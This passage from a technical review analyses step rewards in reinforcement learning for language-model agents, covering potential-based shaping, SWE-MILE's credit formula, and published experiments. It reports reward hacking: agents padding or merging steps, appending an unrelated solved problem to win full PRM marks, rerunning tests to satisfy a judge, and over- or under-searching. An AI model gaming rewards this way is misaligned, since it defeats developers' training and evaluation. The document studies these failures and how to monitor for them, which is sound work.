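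If four successful runs have step totals of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, the last gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. These advantages are as large as those in a group with one failure and three successes, and they stay almost the same if the step rewards have a weight of only 1%. Xu and colleagues present this as a benefit, because the agent can keep learning from groups in which every run succeeded. But if the difference of 0.01 comes from one wrong label, that error affects training as strongly as a real failure would.

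### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding an agent for progress can teach it to repeat the same progress over and over. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle that has to reach a goal. Each move costs 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, for a total of 1, so the agent does best by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal. The slides also describe a real case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

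Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such problems to bonuses that aren't differences in a potential. In their method, called potential-based shaping, each state $s$ has a potential $\Phi(s)$, and a step from $s$ to $s'$ earns an additional reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. For the bicycle, $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal. A move back now reduces the reward by 3 on top of the usual 1, so going forward and back loses 2 in total.

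Suppose a run passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The step that reaches an intermediate state $s_t$ contributes $+\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ to the discounted total, and the step that leaves it contributes $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$. These cancel, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, the rewards in any loop that returns to the same state therefore sum to zero. The SWE-MILE rewards described earlier are differences of this kind with $\gamma = 1$. They total 0.25 for both the complete run and the padded run, and 0.15 for the abandoned run.

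Every run at a task has the same starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$. If the final potential is always zero, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_0)$ from the total reward of every run, so whichever strategy was best before is still best. The theorem also covers decisions in the middle of a run. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the actions keep their ranking.

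A developer can rely on this guarantee under the following conditions:

- The shaping reward adds to the task's own reward and doesn't replace it.
- The potential is a fixed function of the state. The state can include history, such as which files the agent has read.
- The differences use the same discount factor as training, and training counts all later rewards at that discount.
- The potential is zero wherever a run can end. Without discounting, any constant would do.
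- Without discounting, every run eventually ends.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that later work has extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, which matters for a developer who retrains the PRM alongside the agent.

The condition on final potentials is easy to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two end states. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a potential of zero, the better end state is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ with shaping and the worse one is worth $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the worse one whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. The condition also covers states where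 a time limit stops the run, so it applies to every agent with a limited number of turns.

Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero at the state where each run stops. In the abandoned run, the agent would then lose its 0.15 on the last step. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback, which is that all runs that miss the goal then have the same total if only the goal earns a task reward. The method in that paper keeps non-zero final potentials and gives up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning. Developers who want to use step rewards to learn from failed runs face the same choice.

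A PRM can supply the potential if it estimates how much of the task is done. Its errors in the middle of a run cancel along with the potentials. If it scores a state 0.5 too high, the agent gains 0.5 on entering that state and loses 0.5 on leaving. The agent can gain from the error only by ending the run in that state, and not even then if the final potential is zero. The PRM's errors still affect any method that uses the differences in potential at individual steps, including SWE-MILE's credit formula.

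### Why full cancellation hides the useful step

The cancellation that protects against loops also makes it harder to reward a particular step. Many training methods credit each step with all the reward from that point on. With an outcome reward $R$, no discounting and a final potential of zero, the credit for step $t$ is

$$R + (0 - \Phi_{t-1}) = R - \Phi_{t-1}$$

where $\Phi_{t-1}$ is the potential just before the step. The step's own effect on the potential has dropped out. In the invented run, step 2 gets the same credit whether the agent rules out utils.py or lists a directory it has already seen, provided the run still succeeds.

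Subtracting a number fixed before the agent acted doesn't change which actions training favours on average, though it can make the updates less noisy. Shaping can help more in methods that learn to predict future reward. Klassen notes that if the potential equals the best future reward available from each state, every prediction the method has to learn becomes zero, which makes learning easy.

To reward the step that made the progress, a developer therefore has to weight that step's immediate difference more heavily than later differences, which breaks the theorem's conditions.

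### SWE-MILE and the conditions of the theorem

Cui and colleagues describe their method as inspired by potential-based shaping. The table compares its version for fixing bugs with the main conditions.

| Condition | Does SWE-MILE meet it? |
|---|---|
| The task's own reward remains | Yes |
| The potential is a fixed function of the state | Yes, if the state includes the files the agent has seen |
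| Every run ends with the same potential | No, it can end anywhere from −0.12 to 0.25 |
| Later differences count in full | No, they count for a fifth or less |

The different final potentials probably do little harm because they are small. A successful run that ends normally earns at least 1.20 in total, 1 from the outcome and 0.20 from the tests. A failed run earns less than 0.25, so the final potential alone can't make such a success worth less than a failure.

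But it can change how willing an agent is to take risks. Suppose the agent has read the faulty file and can either make a safe edit that fixes one of the two target tests, or attempt a complete fix that works with probability $p$ and otherwise achieves nothing. The safe edit earns a total reward of 0.15 and the complete fix earns $0.05 + 1.2p$ on average, so the safe edit is better if $p$ is below about 8%. With the outcome reward alone, the complete fix would be better whenever $p$ is above zero.

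The treatment of later differences is a bigger departure from the theorem. If $r_t$ is the change in potential at step $t$, the process credit for a well-formed step is

$$C_t = r_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

The second term, the backward credit, passes a share of later progress back to the steps before it. For step 2 of the invented run, it is

$$0.2\left(0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.9^3 \times 0.10 - 0.9^4 \times 0.03 + 0.9^5 \times 0.13\right) \approx 0.033$$

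| Step | Change in potential | Backward credit | Process credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search lists parser.py | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 2. Opens utils.py | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 3. Opens parser.py | 0.04 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| 4. Runs the failing tests | 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 5. Edits the code; A passes | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.116 |
| 6. First half of a change; one test breaks | −0.03 | 0.023 | −0.007 |
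| 7. Second half; everything passes | 0.13 | 0 | 0.130 |
| 8. Submits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the earlier discounted totals, a useless step in place of step 2 would get the same 0.033. Training still favours the direct route, because opening parser.py right after the search would earn 0.069.

The formula also discourages temporary damage more than the theorem would. Suppose a step lowers the potential by $D$ and the next step restores it. The step that did the damage gets

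$$-D + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times D = -0.82D$$

The damaging step gets $-0.82D$, but it would get zero if later differences counted in full. The repair earns $+D$, so the two credits add up to $+0.18D$ instead of cancelling. An agent is unlikely to exploit this, because SWE-MILE applies each credit only to its own step, and the damaging step's credit is still negative. But this also means that the agent gets a negative credit for breaking something it has to break. Step 6 of the invented run gets a credit close to zero only because the next step gains much more than step 6 lost.

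### How the credit changes an advantage

SWE-MILE adds the process credit to an outcome advantage, which is the run's outcome minus the average outcome of the other runs on the same task. Cui and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so the small differences between step credits stay small.

The credit helps good steps in failed runs mainly on tasks that the agent rarely solves. The agent attempts each task 16 times. If one run succeeds, each failed run has an outcome advantage of −1/15, or about −0.07. A step in a failed run that fixes one of two target tests gets 0.10 of credit, which raises its advantage to about 0.03, so training makes the step more likely. If eight runs succeed, each failed run has an outcome advantage of −0.53, and the same step ends up at −0.43, so training makes it less likely.

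For bug fixes, Cui and colleagues discard any group in which all runs have the same outcome and return the task to the pool for another attempt. Step credit therefore has no effect on tasks that the agent never solves. When every run in a group fails, step credit would be the only source of information, so the filter removes some of the cases where it might help most.

### SWE-MILE's results

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python bug-fixing tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four attempts, and the average number of turns per run.

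| Training | Verified: solved | Verified: turns | Pro: solved | Pro: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 85.8 |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 58.2 | 113.5 | 33.9 | 111.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 78.4 |
| SWE-MILE without file credit | 62.0 | 87.3 | 38.0 | 87.8 |
| SWE-MILE without test credit | 60.7 | 96.4 | 35.8 | 95.7 |
| SWE-MILE without backward credit | 61.4 | 94.4 | 38.3 | 89.2 |
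| SWE-MILE without any of this credit | 59.4 | 115.5 | 34.7 | 115.6 |

On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-MILE's solve rate was 5.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's. The version without any of this credit beat GRPO by 1.2 points, so the credit itself added 4.4. On SWE-bench Pro, the credit added 4.6 of the 5.4 points gained. Test credit contributed more than file credit on both benchmarks. Backward credit also helped, although it is one of the features that prevent the theorem from applying to SWE-MILE.

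The full version of SWE-MILE took about as many turns as the untrained model, while the agents trained on outcome rewards took many more. Backward credit is a plausible reason, because steps get more credit when progress follows them sooner.

Another difference in training could have shortened the runs. If a run passes the tests but reaches the limit on turns or context, SWE-MILE reduces its outcome reward to the fraction of the run completed when the agent first solved the task. A task solved at turn 50 of 200 earns 0.25. Training without any of the credit gave such a run a flat 0.6. The agent trained with SWE-MILE therefore had more reason to submit promptly after solving a task.

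As Cui and colleagues increased the weight on files or tests, scores on both benchmarks rose and then fell, and the fall was steeper for tests. They suggest that strong step rewards suppress exploration. A more specific possibility is that larger weights led agents to prefer a safe partial fix to a risky complete one. When the weight on tests is 0.2, the safe fix is the better choice if the complete one has less than about an 8% chance of working. When the weight is 1, that threshold rises to 25%. Nobody has tested whether the agents became more cautious in this way.

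SWE-MILE also did better than GRPO at writing whole repositories, where training started from a larger model. It scored 54.7 to GRPO's 51.3 on one benchmark and 33.1 to 28.0 on another, even though the cancellation doesn't hold for this task because test rewards are capped.

All of these figures come from Cui and colleagues, who also wrote their own versions of the competing methods. In the bug-fixing tests, the strongest competitor used a language-model judge with a list of criteria for each task and reached 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 36.6% on SWE-bench Pro. For every method, they evaluated the agent every five training steps and reported the best result, which tends to raise all the scores. The tables give no margins of error, so the gaps of one or two points between versions of SWE-MILE are uncertain. The lead of more than five points over GRPO on both bug-fixing benchmarks is more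 convincing. It supports using a rule directly as reward on tasks with hidden tests, but a PRM trained to imitate the same rule might not do as well.

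## Behaviour that step rewards have produced in training

We can calculate which behaviour a reward formula favours, but not whether an agent will discover that behaviour in ordinary training. In four published experiments, agents discovered the favoured behaviour, usually within a few hundred updates. The step scores in these experiments came from a language-model judge, from PRMs trained on a language model's labels, or from a mixture of rules and a judge. None came from a PRM trained on a rule's labels, so the results apply to heuristic labels only by analogy, although most of the failures came from how the reward used the scores.

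### A video editor that stopped finishing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that can read images, to edit film trailers. They used 716 training tasks and 81 test tasks from different films. The tasks are of four types:

- **Content Selection:** choose the shots for a stretch of the trailer.
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
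- **Rough Cut:** decide where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions, and render the result.

A run ends when the agent gives a final response or reaches a limit, such as 100 turns.

The step scores came from a judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which graded every turn three times, each time as +1, 0 or −1. It gave +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task, 0 for routine file operations and status updates, and −1 for errors. The outcome reward came from rules, from a different model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) or from both, depending on the task type.

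The agent attempted each task eight times per update, and each turn got the advantage

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{process}}$$

The process term compares the turn's score with the scores of other runs of the same task at the same turn number, and divides by their standard deviation. Three agents were each trained for 50 updates. For the first, $\lambda$ was 0, which leaves only the outcome reward. For the second, $\lambda$ was fixed at 0.5. For the third, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30. The table shows their average test scores over four attempts.

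| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The 0.46 is calculated from the other scores in its row.) With the fixed weight, the agent did worse than with the outcome reward alone on every type except Fine Cut, and on Content Selection it did worse than the untrained model.

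| Training | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Images viewed per run | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

The agent with the fixed weight kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before answering. The change was largest on Narrative Sequencing, where one task is to put seven clips in order. The untrained model averaged 15.3 turns on these tasks, and the agent with the fixed weight averaged 84.6.

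The agent trained with step rewards may still have given good answers in many of the runs where it answered at all. Its Content Selection score is 59% of the score with outcome reward alone, which is what we would see if about two runs in five had delivered nothing and the rest had been just as good. A similar share of all runs hit a limit, though the study doesn't break that share down by task type.

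The judge's criteria plausibly explain this. Suppose that at turn 30, four of the eight runs inspect another frame and score +1, while the other four write their answer to a file and score 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.53, so the process advantage is +0.94 for inspecting a frame and −0.94 for writing the answer. With a weight of 0.5, writing the answer lowers that turn's advantage by 0.47, however good the answer is. An outcome half a standard deviation above average would barely offset this.

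The criteria also did little to stop repeated checking. The judge could penalise repetition only if the agent ran exactly the same command and got matching output three turns in a row, so an agent could avoid the penalty by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

Zhao and colleagues plotted the two rewards separately and found that the process reward rose throughout training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, the average outcome reward in training was 0.257 with step rewards at the fixed weight and 0.356 without them.

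### Why the step rewards still helped on Fine Cut

Even the fixed weight beat the outcome reward alone on Fine Cut tasks, which take the longest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long runs mix good and bad turns, and an outcome reward gives them all the same credit. In the untrained model's Fine Cut runs, the judge scored 16.7% of turns positive and 35.8% negative. In Content Selection, it scored 55.3% positive and 8.7% negative, so giving every turn the same credit did less harm there.

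The untrained model also averaged 87.2 turns on Fine Cut tasks. With the fixed weight, the average was 84.9, so the step rewards didn't make these runs longer. They may have improved what the agent did with its turns without adding the delays that ruined the shorter tasks.

The Fine Cut gain deserves some caution because Fine Cut is the only task type whose outcome score comes entirely from a language model. Different models judge the steps and the outcome, but both belong to the Gemini family and may score the same kind of editing highly. This can't explain all of the agent's gains, because with the decayed weight it also improved on Narrative Sequencing, where a rule compares the answer with the order in the released trailer.

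### What decay fixed and what it cost

Between updates 20 and 30, the decayed weight followed the formula

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

where $u$ is the number of the update. It had fallen to 0.36 by update 21 and 0.06 by update 25, so the agent moved quickly to outcome rewards. The resulting agent had the best overall score, and its Fine Cut score was 45.4% higher than with outcome reward alone. It also kept the habit of looking at the material. It viewed 129.8 images per run, compared with 84.2 for the agent that never had step rewards.

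Some of the unwanted behaviour also remained. The agent made nearly twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcome reward alone, and 6.2% of its runs hit a limit, compared with 0.3%. It scored slightly lower on Content Selection and Rough Cut. For short tasks, the extra calls probably aren't worth making.

A developer also has to decide when the decay should start. Zhao and colleagues chose the interval after seeing the curves from the fixed-weight run, and they continued the decayed run from that run's checkpoint at update 20, so they knew roughly when training would start to go wrong. On new tasks, a developer would have to let one run go wrong first or guess. They trained each version only once, so the 0.034 difference in overall score between the decayed weight and the outcome reward alone is less certain than the failure of the fixed weight.

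### Too few searches, and too many

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, found the opposite behaviour, in which the agent stopped calling its tool. The scores came from a PRM trained on labels that DeepSeek-R1 gave to each search in 10,000 runs on factual questions. A search got a 1 only if it was both necessary and well formulated. People who checked 100 of these runs agreed with 89% of the labels on each criterion.

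The agent could search up to five times per question. The first version of the reward compared each search's score with the average for all searches across all runs on that question. Later searches tended to score lower, which Ma and colleagues attribute to errors carried over from earlier ones.

Suppose two runs score 0.9 and 0.8 on their first searches and 0.6 and 0.3 on their last. The average of all four scores is 0.65, so even the better last search gets a negative advantage. The agent can avoid the negative advantage by answering sooner. The team noticed the problem by plotting the PRM's scores against the number of searches and tracking how many searches the agent made.

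The remedy was to compare each search only with searches at the same position in other runs. In the example, the search that scored 0.6 then gets a positive advantage. On seven sets of questions, the agent made an average of 2.72 searches instead of 2.36. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 41.2% to 42.5%.

This remedy makes the comparison groups smaller, and the agent attempted each question only five times under GRPO. If two of those runs make a fourth search, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same pair of advantages whether the scores are 0.51 and 0.50 or 0.9 and 0.1. If only one run makes a fourth search, there is nothing to compare it with. The step reward is therefore least reliable late in long runs. The video-editing study compares turns in the same way but uses eight runs, so the problem is milder there.

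Ma and colleagues also produced an agent that searched too much. They trained a version of the PRM on labels that covered quality but not whether the search was necessary. The table shows the results for a three-billion-parameter agent trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO.

| Step reward | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 32.8% |
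| Quality only | 3.96 | 31.1% |
| Necessity only | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Both | 2.75 | 34.9% |

Trained on quality labels alone, the agent learned to make many well-phrased searches but answered fewer questions correctly than it did with no step reward. Rewards for valid tool calls encourage the same behaviour.

DeepSeek-R1 is given the whole run when it labels whether a search was necessary, so it may mark a sensible search as unnecessary because the search found nothing. Like other labels for exploratory steps, these could teach the agent to search only when success is likely.

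The results also depended on keeping the step reward small. With PPO, a weight of 0.05 gave the 34.9% above, while a weight of 0.3 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, well below the result without step rewards. With GRPO, the best weight was 0.01. At 0.1, the three-billion-parameter agent reached 42.4%, about the same as the 42.3% it reached with outcome rewards alone.

### Splitting and merging steps

An agent that decides where its steps begin and end can raise a step reward without changing the quality of its work. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports this in mathematics, where a seven-billion-parameter model divided its own solutions into steps. A trained PRM scored the steps, writing out its reasoning before judging each one. A larger language model had produced the PRM's training labels by checking each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step.

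One of their reward formulas was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct according to the PRM, and $y$ is 1 if the PRM accepts the solution as a whole. The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. A problem that took 19 steps after 80 updates took 39 steps after 270, with plain additions spread over several steps.

The incentive to add steps is small but persistent. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the fraction of correct steps, $k/n$, from 0.947 to 0.974 and the reward by about 0.01. GRPO can turn even a difference this small into a large advantage when all the solutions in a group get the same verdict.

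Another formula had the opposite effect, and the model collapsed its solutions into one step. The formula gave each correct step a reward of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps in the solution. It then subtracted the average over all steps in all solutions to the problem and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose one solution has ten correct steps and another does the same work in one. The ten short steps earn 0.1 each and the long step earns 1.0, so the average is 0.18 and the standard deviation is 0.26. After normalization, each short step gets −0.32 and the long step gets +3.16.

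Both problems showed up in plots of the average number of steps. The remedy was a penalty on step count. With such penalties, a method that uses step judgments to withhold credit averaged 44.0% on three test sets, compared with 41.1% for a reward based only on the PRM's final verdict. Without them, the method also led to ever longer solutions. The PRM struggled to judge these solutions and marked few steps as wrong, so the method withheld little credit.

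A penalty on step count punishes a solution that needs 39 steps as much as one padded to that length. The penalty must also suit the reward formula, because penalizing every extra step would strengthen the incentive to merge steps. When an agent's steps are turns, the software sets the step boundaries, which limits both padding and merging, although an agent with a shell can still merge steps.

In a third, cruder exploit, the model attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The PRM scored the appended solution and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 updates, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Training with a reward model that scored only the final answer seemed stable for about 400 updates, then collapsed suddenly.

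Rahman and colleagues stopped this behaviour with a rule that rewards a solution only if it has exactly one answer and nothing after it. The rule has little downside in mathematics, where every solution can have the same format. Such a rule would be harder to write for agents, whose legitimate output varies much more.

### Rerunning tests to satisfy a judge

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents for software and terminal tasks. The agent writes a plan in stages, each with a condition that must hold when the stage ends. Code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a language-model judge checks the rest. Every step in a stage shares the stage's result.

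The agent could easily mislead the judge. For example, if a condition required repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, the agent could satisfy it by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The remedy was a set of rules that detect such behaviour, including consecutive repeats and commands that do nothing. Like SWE-MILE's penalty for malformed calls, these rules can only lower a step's reward.

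The table shows the reward for a step before the comparison between runs. The right-hand column applies if the step breaks a rule.

| Result of the run | Stage condition | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success | Not met | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure | Met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure | Not met | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful run always earns more than one in a failed run, whatever the judge decides about the stage. The penalty for a pointless repeat is largest in a successful run and has no effect in a failed stage of a failed run, where the reward is already −1.2.

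Wang and colleagues tested the rules by training Qwen3.5-9B with and without them for 30 updates. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 44.0% to 56.0% with the rules and to 49.4% without them. The agent trained without the rules repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with them. It also filled its context with repeated reads and echo commands, which only print text.

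With the rules in place, the researchers found almost none of the behaviours that the rules cover. This is limited evidence that the agent wasted fewer steps, because the same rules defined the penalty and measured the behaviour. An agent that alternated between two useless commands might be neither penalised nor counted. The higher success rate is better evidence that the penalty did more than replace one kind of wasted step with another. However, someone has to anticipate each pattern and write a rule for it, and a rule against repeats can also penalise a sensible rerun of an unreliable test.

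Their method also gates the step rewards, applying them to a task's group of runs only if none of the runs succeeded or at least 75% did. In all other groups, each step gets only the run's outcome reward. The outcome reward gives little information when nearly all runs have the same result, so gating restricts the judge's influence to groups where it is most needed.

The drawback is that good steps in failed runs get no credit in the remaining groups. In groups with no successful run, only the stage results and the penalties distinguish the runs, so an error by the judge can do the most damage there. SWE-MILE, which trains agents to fix bugs, avoids this risk by discarding such groups.

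### The case for outcome rewards alone

All these remedies add settings that a developer has to get right, which makes dropping step rewards tempting. Zhao and colleagues cite Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that outcome rewards can suffice for long tasks if the agent explores widely enough.

Several results in these experiments support that view. In video editing, the agent trained on outcome rewards alone improved on every task type and almost always finished within its limits. On the three shorter task types, it averaged 0.559, while the agent with the decayed weight averaged 0.568. That difference hardly justifies using a judge that grades every turn three times. In the search experiments, the trained PRM improved accuracy over outcome rewards by only 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model and algorithm.

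Ma and colleagues also trained the three-billion-parameter agent with StepSearch, an existing method that scores searches for relevance and new information. The agent reached 30.7%, compared with 32.8% with outcome rewards, so a reasonable step reward can do worse than the baseline. The result doesn't show that StepSearch is always harmful, because Ma and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and had an interest in their own method doing better.

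The main counterexample in the video-editing study is Fine Cut, where the outcome reward raised the score by only 0.050 while the decayed step reward raised it by 0.141. This doesn't refute Pu and colleagues, because all three reward schemes used eight runs per task and the study didn't test whether wider exploration would have closed the gap. Eight runs may be too few for a task that averages 87 turns.

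Wang and colleagues report a clearer failure of outcome rewards. On software tasks, their agent trained with outcome rewards alone improved for about 15 updates, then fell back to roughly its starting level by update 20. The agent trained with stage rewards kept improving for all 30 updates. They suspect that outcome rewards reinforced useless steps in successful runs. But the two methods also differ in how they compare and average steps, so the rewards may not be the only cause of the difference. The video editor trained with outcome rewards alone did not collapse this way in 50 updates.

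A fairer comparison would give the outcome-only agent the computation that step scoring uses. The PRM in the search experiments made each update only 8.8% longer, which would allow few extra runs. A judge that reads every turn can use much more computation, which might be better used for more attempts at each task.

### Signals to watch during training

Developers need to plot the step reward and the outcome reward separately, because their sum can rise while the agent gets worse. For example, with a process weight of 0.5, a rise of 0.3 in the average step score adds 0.15 to the total. If the outcome reward falls by 0.1, the total still rises by 0.05. When a model also supplies the outcome reward, as in the mathematics experiment, both curves can look good even if the agent is getting worse, so developers also need to test the agent regularly on tasks with known answers.

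A trial run also has to last long enough to reveal problems that appear late. The video editor's outcome reward began to fall only after update 30, so a trial of 20 updates would have missed the decline. Frequent checkpoints reduce how much training must be repeated when a problem is found late. Zhao and colleagues saved one every two updates, so they could return to update 20 and continue with a falling weight.

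The share of runs that hit a limit was the clearest warning in that experiment, and recording it takes no extra computation. Turns and tool calls are also worth tracking separately for each type of task. With the fixed weight, the average number of turns doubled across all tasks, but it rose more than fivefold on Narrative Sequencing and fell slightly on Fine Cut.

Longer reasoning and more inspection aren't reliable signs of trouble. The agent with the decayed weight had the best scores, even though it wrote more reasoning per turn than the agent with the fixed weight (1,035 characters compared with 761) and used phrases that suggest self-correction in more of its turns (36.0% compared with 24.8%). It also viewed nearly as many images. Longer reasoning and more inspection become worrying when fewer runs finish or the outcome reward falls.

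An unexpected drop in tool calls can mean that the agent has become more efficient or that it is avoiding penalties. Accuracy on questions that need several searches helps to distinguish the two. A simple check before training is to plot the average step score against the step's position in the run. If later steps score lower, a reward that compares all steps with one average will encourage shorter runs.

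The number of stages also matters when an agent writes its own plan. On one terminal task, four successive versions of Wang and colleagues' larger agent met the conditions for 2 of 8, 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and 5 of 5 stages. The agent eventually solved the task, so the progress was real, but the share of stages met also rose because the plans got shorter. Their method gives planning steps only the outcome reward, which weakens the incentive to write plans that are easy to satisfy.

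The monitor should measure repetition in a way that is not part of the reward. If the penalty covers identical consecutive commands, the monitor could count near-identical commands anywhere in the run. Reading about 20 failed runs with high step rewards at every evaluation would also help. Anyone who had read such a sample in the mathematics experiment would have seen the appended problems at once.
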